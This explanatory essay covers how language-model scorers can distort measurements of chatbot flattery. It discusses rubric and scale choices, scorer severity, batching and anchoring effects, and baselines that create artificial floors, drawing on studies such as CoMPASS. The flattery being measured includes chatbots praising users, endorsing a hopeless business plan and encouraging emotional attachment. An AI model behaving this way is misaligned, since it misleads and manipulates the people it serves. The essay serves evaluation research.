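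On a common scale from 0 to 100, average scores under the new rubrics ranged from 7.6 points lower to 7.9 points higher than under the original. Repeating an identical request changed individual scores by an average of 1.4 points or less. The new rubrics changed both the number of levels and their wording, so either could have caused the shifts. The texts mostly kept their ranking. For Jev, one of the models, scores under the new rubrics had rank correlations of 0.963 to 0.996 with the original scores. But a rule such as "release the model if its flattery score is below 20" could give different answers under different rubrics.

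Other questions in the same prompt can also shift a score. A scorer that rates several qualities at once may let one overall impression influence all of them, which educational researchers call a halo effect. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the audit of essay scoring, six inexpensive models rated five aspects of each essay. Ratings of different aspects remained correlated after accounting for essay quality, with a median residual correlation of 0.31. Scoring each aspect in a separate call reduced this to 0.16. Similarly, if one prompt asks for both warmth and flattery scores, a cooler tone may lower both.

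### Cues about the text, and its language

Agrawal and Mamidi also added invented feedback to the prompt, telling the scorer that earlier readers had rated the text highly or poorly. In every test, the average score was higher with favourable feedback than with unfavourable feedback, by 3.0 to 21.2 points out of 100. The largest difference was for Perplexity Decider on humour. That model gave identical scores when they repeated an unchanged request, so a perfectly repeatable scorer can still be easy to influence.

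The experiment covers only these specialised models, and ordinary scorers may react more or less strongly. But such cues occur naturally in tests of flattery. A user may mention that a tutor loved their essay, and the scorer needs to see that message to judge the reply. If one condition has more messages like this than another, its scores may differ for that reason alone. Using the same messages in every condition avoids this. Labels such as "strong discouragement" in the scoring prompt could also act as cues, but a researcher can remove them.

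The language of the text can also shift the score. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) took English instructions and responses, along with professional translations into 22 other languages, and had four models rate the responses from 1 to 5. Average scores differed between languages by roughly 0.4 to 0.5 points, with Hindi and Hebrew near the top and Italian, French and Spanish near the bottom. In a follow-up with two more scorers, the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring languages was 0.55 to 0.63 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.71 to 1.28 points for Qwen3-32B.

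The instructions to the scorer were also in each language, so these ratings don't separate the effect of the scoring prompt from that of the response. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in four reward models, which are trained to output a score directly and were given no rubric. The language of the instruction and response is therefore enough to cause a shift. The language of the scoring prompt can also contribute. When Kim and colleagues kept the answers in English and translated only the scoring prompt into Korean, the scores became more sensitive to the choice of range.

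Pairwise tests largely miss this kind of shift. One reward model, Skywork-LLaMA-8B, picked the better of two responses to safety questions 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. When Zhou and colleagues set one threshold for all languages at the median score, 23% of the English responses passed, compared with 67% of the Ukrainian ones, although the content was the same.

The cause is still unclear. Scores tend to be higher in languages that are less common on the web and in languages where responses are harder for the model to predict. But language still helped predict the score after Zhou and colleagues accounted for how hard the responses were to predict. Within a single language, conversational responses that were harder to predict tended to get lower scores. These scores measured quality, so it isn't known whether a flattery score would rise or fall in the same languages. A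 multilingual study can avoid the question by comparing conditions only within each language.

### Severity and compression

Scorers given the same prompt can still differ in severity, a steady tendency to rate lower or higher than others do. *LLM Judges as Raters* measured severity in a pre-registered study, whose hypotheses and analysis rules were fixed before the main data collection. Twelve models scored the 977 Brazilian essays three times each, using the exam's official criteria. On the scale from 0 to 1000, the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human grades and the most severe averaged 189 points below them, a spread of 219 points.

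The audit compared the models with trained humans on four sets of English essays, each scored by two trained raters. The two humans differed in average severity by 0.7% to 1.0% of the scale, while the spread across 11 models was 15% to 33%. Eleven raters tend to have a wider spread than two, so the audit also compared standard deviations. By that measure, the models' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the humans'.

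Correlations with human grades did not reveal these differences in severity. On the Brazilian essays, the correlations were between 0.47 and 0.56 for all 12 models, including the most lenient and the most severe. Repeated calls don't help either, because a scorer that is 189 points too severe on average will still be that severe after more calls.

Severity also depends on the prompt. Rewording the Portuguese rubric changed the models' order from lenient to severe only a little (a rank correlation of 0.89), but rewording the English rubric changed it much more (0.56). A researcher therefore can't correct a score by subtracting a model's published severity. The correction requires texts of known level, scored with the same prompt.

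A new version of the scoring model can also raise or lower scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Brazilian essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite did. If a provider replaced the scorer halfway through an experiment on flattery, the change could create a drop in scores between two conditions or hide a real one.

Compression is a different kind of error, in which weak texts score too high and strong ones too low. On the Brazilian essays, noise in the human grades made it hard to tell how much of this pattern was real.

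The English essays allowed a fairer test, because the audit could group them by the first human's score and compare the models with the second human, whose errors didn't influence the grouping. All 11 models still showed compression on two of the four sets. It was absent on the third set and reversed on the fourth, which contained long narratives. Compression is therefore real on some tasks, but it can't be assumed for flattery without a test.

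Both errors can produce a floor. Suppose that the true levels of flattery in the invented experiment are the standalone scores, 7, 5, 3, 2 and 1. One scorer rates every reply 2 points too low but can't go below 0. Another moves every reply towards 5, the middle of the scale, keeping only 30% of its distance from the middle, and then rounds to a whole number. If all the replies within a condition are equally flattering, the scores are these:

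| | Strong encouragement | Mild encouragement | Baseline | Mild discouragement | Strong discouragement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True level | 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Scorer that rates 2 points too low | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Scorer that compresses | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A reader would wrongly conclude from the first scorer's results that mild discouragement had already removed all flattery from the replies, and from the second's that they still contain a good deal of flattery that no instruction can reduce.

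Before rounding, the compressed scores for the last three conditions are 4.4, 4.1 and 3.8. Real replies vary within a condition, so some would round up and others down, and the averages would fall slowly instead of staying at exactly 4. In a small sample, this could easily look like a plateau.

The encouraged conditions partly test this. Compression of this kind shrinks every difference by the same proportion, so the 2 points between strong and mild encouragement would shrink to 0.6 before rounding. If the scores above the baseline are far apart and only those below it are nearly equal, uniform compression can't be the whole explanation. The bottom of the scale, a scorer that avoids low numbers, or a real floor would fit that pattern better.

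### Crowding and probability-weighted scores

Rounding caused part of the problem in that example. Scorers add to it by clustering their scores on a few numbers, as GPT-5-mini did with 5 and 7.0, and as GPT-5 did when it used only about 20 of 101 possible values in Landesberg's data. Some of this clustering is justified, because GPT-5-mini answered most of the mathematics questions correctly and many of its top scores were probably right. But when different texts get the same score, the scorer may have detected a difference that the printed number omits.

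A language model chooses each word or number from a set of probabilities. At temperature 0 it prints the most probable one and discards the rest. A probability-weighted score uses all of them:

expected score = Σ k · p(k)

Here p(k) is the probability that the scorer gives to the score k. Suppose p(0), p(1) and p(2) are 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15 for a mildly discouraged reply, and 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 for a strongly discouraged one. The scorer prints 0 both times, but the expected scores are 0.60 and 0.12. An apparent floor in the printed scores may therefore be a continuing decline in the expected scores.

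Many commercial models don't reveal these probabilities, but a researcher can estimate the same kind of quantity by running the same prompt many times at a higher temperature and averaging the results, though this costs more. Repeated runs are also better when the scorer writes out its reasoning before the number. By the end of the reasoning, nearly all the probability may be on a single score, and only a fresh run would show that the reasoning could have gone differently. On a range such as 0–100, the probabilities are also harder to interpret because a model may produce a number in several pieces, and the probability of a first "1" then includes 1, 10 and 100.

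Weighting scores by probability recovers detail, but it doesn't correct bias in the scorer's probabilities. On the 0–4 range, Fujinuma found that the smaller Qwen models gave the highest probability to 2, while human raters most often gave a 3. An average over those probabilities would still lean towards 2. Weighting also doesn't make a severe scorer less severe, and expected scores still flatten near the end of the scale.

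Fujinuma's own remedy tries to remove the bias using a second, smaller model from the same family, which is usually biased towards the same numbers. It subtracts a fraction of the smaller model's log-probability for each score from the main model's. For the largest Qwen model on the 2–6 range, this raised the rank correlation with human ratings from 0.302 to 0.412. The average gain for the larger Llama model was much smaller, from 0.334 to 0.352. The method also needs two related models whose probabilities the researcher can read, which rules out many of the strongest scorers.

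### When a concrete rubric helps

Scorers and scales matter less when the property is easy to check. Kim and colleagues found that changing the scale's range moved 11.8% of scores by more than 10 points on benchmarks with verifiable answers and 19.9% on benchmarks that call for more judgement. But scores on Arena-Hard, a set of open-ended requests, were steadier than those on competition mathematics, perhaps because nearly all of its answers scored close to the maximum.

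Kim and colleagues added an instruction to the scoring prompt telling the scorer to give the stated maximum to any fully correct or excellent answer. For mathematics on the 6.2–7.2 range, the share of scores that moved by more than 10 points fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. On Arena-Hard it fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%. Defining the maximum worked better for mathematics, where the scorer could check whether an answer was correct, than for Arena-Hard, where "excellent" left more room for interpretation.

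The results of Li, Zhao and colleagues seem to fit this. On the 0–5 range, the reliability of the six models as a panel was 0.963 for toxicity but only 0.573 for summaries, although the students reached 0.930 on the same summaries. But the intraclass correlation also depends on how much the texts differ. The average gap between students and models was similar for summaries (10.0% of the scale) and for judgements of whether two sentences mean the same (10.2%), but agreement was 0.582 for summaries and 0.905 for the sentence judgements. An error of a given size lowers the correlation more when the texts differ less. Replies on a plateau differ little by definition, so a scorer's good agreement on a varied set of replies is weak evidence of its accuracy on a plateau.

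A detailed rubric alone doesn't make scorers agree. The models in the essay audit had the official criteria and still differed by 219 points. To apply those criteria, scorers had to judge quality, whereas a rubric for flattery can list things to look for. A score of 0 could mean that the reply contains no praise of the user or their work, and a score of 1 that it contains a single mild compliment. Scorers using such a rubric should agree more, especially at the bottom of the scale, because they only have to recognise a compliment, not weigh its importance.

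However, a more concrete rubric can miss more flattery. Under this definition, a reply that endorses a hopeless business plan but contains no praise would score 0. If a stricter instruction then makes the model criticise the plan, the score can't fall any further. Every scorer would give both replies a 0, a floor created by the rubric.

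## How other texts and earlier scores in view change a score

A study of flattery may need thousands of scores. To save money, researchers often put many texts into one prompt or score them in one long conversation. The scorer then has other texts in view when it judges each one, which can change the score.

### Contrast and assimilation in human judgement

Psychologists first described the effect in people, and it can take the form of contrast or assimilation. Contrast makes a text look worse beside a better one, or less flattering beside a gushing one. Assimilation moves the judgement towards the neighbouring text or score. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, describe an example of assimilation from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Participants saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage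 of African countries in the United Nations. They answered 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory, published in 1965, accounts for contrast. According to the theory, people judge an item partly by where it lies between the extremes they have seen and partly by its rank:

judgement = w·R + (1 − w)·F

R = (S − Sₘᵢₙ) / (Sₘₐₓ − Sₘᵢₙ)

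F = (rank − 1) / (N − 1)

S is the item's actual value, N is the number of items, ranks count up from the lowest, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose a rater with w = 0.5 sees a reply with a flattery level of 3 in three different batches:

| Levels in the batch | R | F | Judgement, on a scale from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, **3**, 5, 6, 7 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 2.9 |
| 1, 2, 2, **3**, 7 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 5.4 |
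| 1, **3**, 4, 4, 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 3.8 |

The first two batches have the same extremes, so the rise from 2.9 to 5.4 comes entirely from rank. In the third batch, the reply has the same rank as in the first but looks more flattering because the most flattering reply there is milder.

If every reply in a batch becomes less flattering by the same amount, R and F don't change. A rater who followed the formula exactly and saw each condition in a separate batch could therefore give mild and strong discouragement the same average score, which would look like a floor. Real raters also remember what they saw before the batch, so the effect should be weaker.

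Seeing two items together can also reverse which one people value more. In 1996, Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 for the intact one or $20 for the torn one. People who saw both offered $19 for the intact one and $27 for the torn one.

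Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to evaluate alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect. A flattering reply may have both kinds of feature. A scorer can easily detect the phrase "brilliant essay" in a single reply, but it may detect missing criticism only when the reply is shown beside one that lists the essay's faults. The ranking of replies could then depend mainly on their compliments in standalone scoring and on the criticism they leave out in comparisons.

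### Many texts in one prompt

*Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tested how judging texts in batches affects a model's verdicts. Five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judged 2,000 texts on each of three tasks: the harmfulness of social-media comments, the correctness of students' short answers, and the star ratings of reviews. Each model judged every text alone and then in batches of 25, returning all 25 verdicts in one output. Xie and Alanwar repeated the batches three times, with texts assigned at random each time, and converted the verdicts into yes-or-no decisions, such as whether an answer is correct.

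Assigning the texts to new batches changed 11% to 22% of the decisions about harm and short answers. As a control, Xie and Alanwar kept the batches the same and made trivial edits, such as renaming the texts' labels or rewording the instruction. The most disruptive of these edits changed only 4.2% to 8.4% of decisions. On star ratings, where the models agreed closely with the true ratings, new batches changed 2.9% to 3.9% of decisions. For four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, new batches changed 6% to 15% of the decisions about harm and short answers.

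A scorer's high confidence is little evidence that its score would stay the same with other texts in view. Qwen3-4B marked one student's answer as correct with a probability of 0.97 when it graded the answer alone. In one batch, it marked the same answer as only partly correct, with a probability that rounds to 1.00. Weighting scores by probability would not have revealed that the verdict depended on the batch.

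To find out what about the batches mattered, Xie and Alanwar varied the order of the neighbours, the text's own position and the choice of neighbours. They assumed that a hidden score lies behind each decision, and differences between batches accounted for 6% to 24% of its variance. The order of the neighbours accounted for 42% to 69% of that part, and the text's own position for 9% to 32%. In a follow-up in which the models judged each batch in nine different orders, the choice of neighbours accounted for 11% to 22%. The choice of neighbours therefore explains at most about 5% of the total variance.

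Even small shares of variance can change many decisions. If the threshold is at the median and the batch contributes a share D of the variance, the proportion of decisions that differ between two batches is

arccos(1 − D) / π

This gives 4.5% for D = 0.01 and 14.4% for D = 0.10. A small shift in score is enough to move a text across the threshold if it is already close. An accuracy check can easily miss these crossings because they go in both directions. On harm and short answers, batching changed AUROC (how well the scores rank positive cases above negative ones) by only −0.033 to +0.010.

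For some models, batching also changed the overall share of comments flagged as harmful. Gemma-4 flagged 49% when it judged the comments one at a time and 31% when it judged them in batches. Granite's share fell from 59% to 43%, while GLM-4's stayed at 48% and Qwen3-4B's rose slightly, from 58% to 60%. If a researcher had used Gemma-4 to score one condition one comment at a time and another in batches, the measured harm rate could have dropped sharply even if both conditions contained the same comments.

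Averaging over more batches removes little of this difference. On the harm and short-answer tasks, a single batch disagreed with the standalone verdict 16.0% of the time, and the majority verdict of 15 random batches still disagreed 12.6% of the time. On the texts where the two differed, the batch majority matched the human label more often than the standalone verdict did in four of the ten combinations of model and task, so a batch verdict that differs from the standalone one isn't necessarily wrong.

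Xie and Alanwar also tested whether the neighbours' texts or the model's verdicts on them cause the effect. They stopped the model just before its verdict on a chosen text and edited what came earlier. Replacing the earlier verdicts with ones from another batch changed 7% to 23% of decisions, and replacing the neighbours' texts changed 9% to 26%, so hiding earlier verdicts would not be enough. Small batches don't solve the problem either. With only five texts in a prompt, 9% to 16% of decisions differed from those the model made when it judged each text alone.

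### Other answers shown as background

A scorer may also see texts that it doesn't have to judge, such as a discussion several models had before one of them answered the question. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, tested whether seeing such texts changes an answer's rating. Models answered 1,500 questions after reading statements from six invented people, who were all correct, all wrong or evenly split. Scorers then rated each answer's truthfulness twice on a scale of 1 to 5. They saw only the question and answer for the blind rating, and also saw the six statements for the informed rating.

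Guerra and colleagues analysed the ratings with a model in which a scorer's tendency to give a high rating is

α(θ − β) + γd

θ is the quality of the answer, β is the scorer's severity, and α is how sharply the scorer separates good answers from bad ones. The last term applies only to informed ratings, where d is 1 if the six people were all correct, 0 if they were split and −1 if they were all wrong. A scorer with a positive γ rates an answer higher when it appears with correct statements and lower when it appears with wrong ones, and a scorer with a negative γ does the opposite.

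On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, γ was +0.64 for Mistral-7B, −0.33 for Gemma-2-9B, −0.24 for Llama-3.1-8B, −0.17 for GPT-5.4-mini and −0.10 for GPT-4o. These values are on the model's hidden scale, so they don't translate directly into rating points. Qwen2.5-7B showed almost no effect on TruthfulQA, but its γ was +0.26 and +0.46 on the other two benchmarks, so the effect depends on the questions as well as the scorer.

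Mistral's behaviour resembles assimilation, while Gemma's and Llama's resembles contrast. However, the statements also contain information about the right answer, which can justify a change in rating. The analysis doesn't account for whether an answer agreed with the statements, so it can't separate a justified change from undue influence. It also has no term for a shift that any discussion would cause, whatever its content.

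Guerra and colleagues checked the rating scale with calibration texts, whose level is known in advance. The four open scorers rated the correct answer to each question and one wrong answer, without being told which was which. They gave the correct answers an average of 3.91 and the wrong ones 2.32, although the lowest rating, 1, was meant for clear falsehoods. A set of entirely false answers would therefore have averaged well above the bottom of the scale and could have seemed to contain some truth.

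When the prompt included the correct answer as a reference, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60. The gap overstates how well the scorer could judge answers, because the reference was the same text as the correct answer being rated, and the scorer only had to notice the match. Guerra and colleagues used these clearer ratings to set their scale, but the scorers rated the experimental answers without a reference, so the ratings made without a reference are the better guide to how well the scorers could judge those answers.

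### An earlier score in view

Some systems ask a model to revise a text until it scores high enough, and the next scorer may see the previous score. Kapetanovic and colleagues imitated this with 20 fixed texts, including summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers. Eight models scored them from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. Some prompts included no history, some stated that the text was a revision, and some also gave the attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew the earlier score at random between 0 and 3.99, so it was unrelated to the text's quality.

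Average scores for seven of the eight models were lower with the full history than with no history. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41. Llama-3.3-70B's fell by only 0.03, and Llama-3.1-8B's showed no clear change. The share of scores that reached the pass mark fell by 22 percentage points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 14 for GPT-4.1.

The drop fits assimilation because every random score was below the pass mark, but the number itself may not have caused it. In a closer test on one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision and 4.36 with the full history. GPT-4.1 gave each possible score almost the same probability whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. If it had been moving its score towards the earlier number, 1.0 should have lowered the score more than 3.9 did. GPT-4.1 may instead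 have responded to the implication that an earlier scorer had failed the text.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tried warning GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and other revision details. They tested this on a single summary, where the size of the earlier score did matter:

| Prompt | Score with no history | Score with the full history | Change | Rise in score per extra point of earlier score |
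|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | 0.27 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 |

With the warning, whether the earlier score was high or low no longer affected the new one, but the full history still lowered the new score by about as much as before. A researcher who compared only the effects of high and low earlier scores would wrongly conclude that the warning had worked. The warning also raised the score when there was no history to disregard. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step increased the drop to 0.63 points.

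The same warning seemed to work when GPT-4.1 judged whether 219 marketing messages complied with rules. Without the warning, showing a wrong earlier label lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not a wrong label was in view, although the uncertainty is about five points either way. A warning's success on one task is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

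Showing a scorer earlier scores is especially risky when a researcher rescores replies to check a floor. If the second scorer sees the low scores from the first, it may lower its own. The two would then seem to agree even if only the first had trouble registering lower levels of flattery.

### Earlier verdicts in the same conversation

A scorer that judges texts one after another in a single conversation also has its own earlier verdicts in view. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested 12 models on yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for use, comments were appropriate and meals were healthy. Each model judged 63 items at the start of a conversation and again after 5 to 50 earlier judgements, which were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly split. The history changed a model's most common verdict in 15.3% of cases, from 6.4% for meals to 29.3% for code.

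The direction of the change is less clear. Temkit describes a pull towards the tone of the earlier verdicts and a general drift towards "no", but its figures imply a drift towards "yes". The study measures the change in the probability of a target answer, which is "no" after mostly negative or evenly divided histories and "yes" after mostly positive ones. The average change was −0.113 after negative histories, −0.101 after divided ones and +0.053 after positive ones, so "yes" became more likely in all three cases.

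In the study's separate test on code, both negative and positive histories also raised the probability of "yes" for GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B. If the definition is correct as printed, most of the change doesn't depend on the tone of the history, and the rest is a contrast effect, since "yes" became most likely after a run of "no". The study is good evidence that earlier verdicts affect later ones, but it doesn't establish that later verdicts drift towards the tone of earlier ones.

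Evenly divided histories had almost as large an effect as negative ones, so shuffling the texts would not remove the problem. Keeping conversations short may not help much either, because 5 earlier judgements changed verdicts about as much as 50. When Temkit replaced the earlier judgements with 50 factual questions, such as the capital of France, the average change on code fell from 0.30 to 0.05 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from 0.45 to 0.18 for Llama 3.2 3B. Most of the effect therefore came from judging other items rather than from the conversation's length.

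The effect was about twice as large for items on which a model gave inconsistent verdicts without any history. Replies near an apparent floor may be similarly hard to judge, since any flattery in them is slight.

### Why no single correction works

None of these experiments measured flattery, and most of the scorers were small or are now outdated. The experiments still show that the direction of the shift can differ between scorers, even with the same texts and prompt. A correction that works for one scorer could therefore double another's error.

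Suppose a researcher scores each condition of the invented flattery experiment in its own batches. Suppose also that the scorers treat a level of 3 as normal. One scorer shows contrast and lowers a score by half the amount by which the neighbours' average exceeds 3, or raises it if their average is below 3. Another shows assimilation and makes the opposite adjustment. The average scores would be these:

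| | Strong encouragement | Mild encouragement | Baseline | Mild discouragement | Strong discouragement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True level | 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Scorer that shows contrast | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Scorer that shows assimilation | 9 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |

The first scorer halves the real decline, so a small study could mistake the decline for a plateau. The second gives strongly discouraged replies a 0 although some flattery remains. Mixing the conditions evenly in every batch would make the differences between conditions correct, but the averages themselves would still be wrong. The neighbours' average would be about 3.6 for every condition, so each scorer would shift all five averages by the same 0.3 points.

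The more reliable solution is to score each text in a fresh call, with no other candidate texts, earlier scores or verdicts in view. This gives every text the same context, but it doesn't guarantee a correct score. Xie and Alanwar stress that judging a text alone is just one more context.

Many providers charge less for instructions that stay the same from call to call, which lowers the cost of fresh calls. If the instructions are 1,000 tokens, each reply is 300, and repeated instructions cost a tenth of the normal price, a fresh call costs as much as 400 ordinary input tokens. Scoring 25 replies in one call without the discount costs the equivalent of 340 tokens per reply. To get the discount, the shared instructions have to come before the reply, and some providers also require a minimum prompt length.

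A researcher who already has batched scores can rescore a few hundred of the replies individually and count how many scores change. Rescoring the same replies individually with a slightly reworded prompt shows how much change to expect when no other replies are in view. If the batched scores differ from the individual scores by much more than that, the other replies in the batch or the reply's position in it probably had an effect.

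Fresh calls don't remove the effects of scale, rubric or severity. They must also still include any context the question requires, such as the user's message or, in a comparison, the baseline.

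## How a baseline used as reference creates an artificial floor

Scoring each reply in a fresh call keeps the scorer from seeing the other replies, but a researcher who asks how a reply differs from the baseline still has to include the baseline. The baseline can then stop scores from falling while the texts keep changing, either because the question allows no answer below the baseline or because the scorer gives the same rating to everything at or below it. Subtracting a baseline score that is already near zero has a similar effect, as does comparing every condition with texts that nearly always win.

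### A question with no answer below the baseline

In the invented experiment, the levels of flattery are 7, 5, 3, 2 and 1, and the baseline's level is 3. If t is the level of a reply and r is the level of the reference, the question "how much more flattering is the reply?" produces

score = max(0, t − r)

The differences for mild and strong discouragement are −1 and −2, and both turn into 0. Since r is part of the formula, a different reference moves the floor:

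| Level of the reference | Strong encouragement | Mild encouragement | Baseline | Mild discouragement | Strong discouragement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a reference at level 1, the whole decline reappears. With one at level 5, even mild encouragement seems to do nothing.

Real scores are noisier than this. Replies vary within a condition, baseline replies vary too, and the scorer isn't perfectly consistent. Suppose the difference between a reply and its reference follows a normal distribution with mean d and a standard deviation of 1. The expected score is then

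d·Φ(d) + φ(d)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and φ is its density.

| | Strong encouragement | Mild encouragement | Baseline | Mild discouragement | Strong discouragement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference d | 4 | 2 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Expected score | 4.00 | 2.01 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Replies that score above 0 | 100% | 98% | 50% | 16% | 2% |

The average score still falls slightly, because a few discouraged replies happen to be more flattering than the baseline replies they are compared with. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between mild and strong discouragement at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need roughly 100 replies per condition, compared with 16 if the scorer could give negative scores.

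The baseline's own score of 0.40 is also misleading. Its fresh replies are no more flattering on average than the references, but the question captures only the chance differences toward more flattery, so those toward less don't cancel them out. Comparing each reference with itself would give 0 and hide this effect.

Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026), in *Same Output, Different Gold*, measured what happens when a reference partly copies one of the outputs under assessment. Two annotators had marked personal information in customer-service texts in six languages. Kulshreshtha and colleagues scored each annotator's unchanged work against two answer keys, the official one and a new one by independent experts. With the experts' key, the first annotator's score fell from 91.62 to 86.67 out of 100, while the second's fell by only 2.00 points. Where the annotators had disagreed and nobody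 had adjudicated, the official key nearly always kept the first annotator's version.

Those outputs were human labels, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about flattery scores. The problem is easy to avoid by using one set of baseline replies as references and a separate set as the baseline condition.

### A baseline that the scorer treats as normal

A scale from −10 (far less flattering) to +10 (far more flattering) should remove the floor, unless the scorer takes the baseline to be the normal amount of flattery and gives the same rating to everything at or below it. The scores would then again be 4, 2, 0, 0 and 0, even though ten lower ratings were available. In a milder case, the scorer might count only a fifth of any shortfall. Mild and strong discouragement would then come to −0.2 and −0.4, and a scorer limited to whole numbers would usually give both a 0.

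Swapping the two replies can expose an artificial floor. The two ratings of a pair should add up to zero, apart from noise and any effect of position. Suppose the scorer rates the strongly discouraged reply 0 with the baseline reply as the reference, but rates the baseline reply +2 when the two are swapped. The scorer can evidently detect the difference between them, even though the first rating was 0.

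A rubric can create the same artificial floor even when the grader sees no baseline reply. If the rubric defines a 0 as "no more flattery than a typical assistant's reply", every reply below the typical level gets a 0.

The evidence for this mechanism is indirect. Singh and colleagues came closest to testing it in CoMPASS, their study of users' attachment to chatbots. Their scale has a rating below neutral, and GPT-5.2 rarely used it. But the "baseline" in that study was a sentence in the rubric, not a reference reply shown to the scorers.

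### How a raised floor changed the results of CoMPASS

Claude Sonnet 4 played the user in all 800 conversations, as one of four characters: a student, an aspiring writer, a lawyer or a widowed engineer. In four conditions, the user put pressure on the chatbot by gradually treating it as a person, expressing affection for it, handing decisions over to it, or doing all three. In the control condition, the user did none of these. Each conversation had at most 12 turns. Singh and colleagues then subtracted each chatbot's average score in the control conversations from its average under pressure.

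GPT-5.2 tended to give a 1 where Claude Sonnet 4 gave a 0, which raised the control averages and shrank many of the differences. The two sets of scores led to opposite conclusions about statistical significance in 10 of the 24 planned comparisons for single kinds of pressure, and the direction of the effect differed in 7 of the 24. Claude Sonnet 4's scores fell under pressure in one comparison and GPT-5.2's in eight. In GPT-5.2's scores, both Claude chatbots in the study encouraged attachment less when the user pressed for it, whatever the kind of pressure.

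A raised floor alone would shrink an effect to zero but wouldn't reverse it. The reversal may occur because a refusal is only obvious when the user has asked for something. Suppose GPT-5.2 gives every control turn a 1, and under pressure gives a 0 to the 20% of turns with an explicit refusal and a 1 to the rest. The average falls from 1.0 to 0.8. If a scorer gives the control turns a 0, the average can't fall. Singh and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits Claude Haiku 4.5, which refused so persistently that the simulated user gave up in 71 of 80 pressured conversations.

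They suspect the rubric clause about ordinary empathy, which they call a contextual baseline. The scores for individual behaviours offer some support. GPT-5.2's average was higher on all seven behaviours, but the gap was only 0.34 and 0.42 for two of the three that the clause covers, compared with 0.68 to 0.86 for the other five. We would expect this if Claude Sonnet 4 applied the clause only to the behaviours it covers and GPT-5.2 applied it to all seven.

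However, the clause can't be the whole cause, because Singh and colleagues added it in response to pilot runs in which the two scorers already used the scale differently. They also tried a narrower version of the clause, but they report only its effect on the correlation between the scorers. That correlation barely moved for dependency (from 0.808 to 0.796) and fell slightly for treating the chatbot as a person (from 0.550 to 0.521). These figures don't show whether GPT-5.2's scores came down.

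The chatbots' order held across scorers because the chatbots differ so much. Within a single chatbot's conversations, the scorers' rank correlation averaged only 0.47, and for the least consistent chatbot it was 0.17. These lower correlations are the relevant ones because every planned comparison was within a single chatbot. Singh and colleagues had no human ratings, and they don't claim that Claude Sonnet 4's lower scores are the correct ones.

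### Subtracting a baseline that is already low

A researcher can score every reply alone and subtract the baseline afterwards, so that the scorer never sees it. This avoids both problems with the scorer's question, but the result still has a limit:

lowest possible change = lowest rating − baseline score

If the baseline averages 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 10, no instruction can lower the average score by more than 0.3, while encouragement can raise it by up to 9.7. A chart of the changes would show a large effect above the baseline and almost none below it, even if discouragement removed every compliment the scorer could detect.

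The limit also applies to each message. An average of 0.3 could come from 70% of baseline replies scoring 0 and 30% scoring 1. In a study with 200 messages, only the 60 whose baseline replies score 1 could then show a fall when flattery is discouraged. This floor is artificial if the replies that score 0 contain a little flattery that the scorer doesn't register, but not if they contain no flattery to remove.

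CoMPASS illustrates both cases. With Claude Sonnet 4 as scorer, a safety measure could lower the control average by at most 0.289 on a scale that runs to 3. With GPT-5.2 as scorer, the average could in principle fall by 1.207, but the measured drop would probably be much smaller because GPT-5.2 seldom gives a 0. Singh and colleagues also use lack of room to explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6's dependency score fell by 0.156 under pressure instead of rising. That explanation is doubtful, because the control average was 0.501, which left about 2.5 points for a rise.

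An error in the baseline's score affects every difference calculated from it. If the scorer rated only the baseline replies too low, as 1 instead of 3, the changes for the other four conditions would be +6, +4, +1 and 0. Mild discouragement would then seem to increase flattery, and strong discouragement would seem to have no effect.

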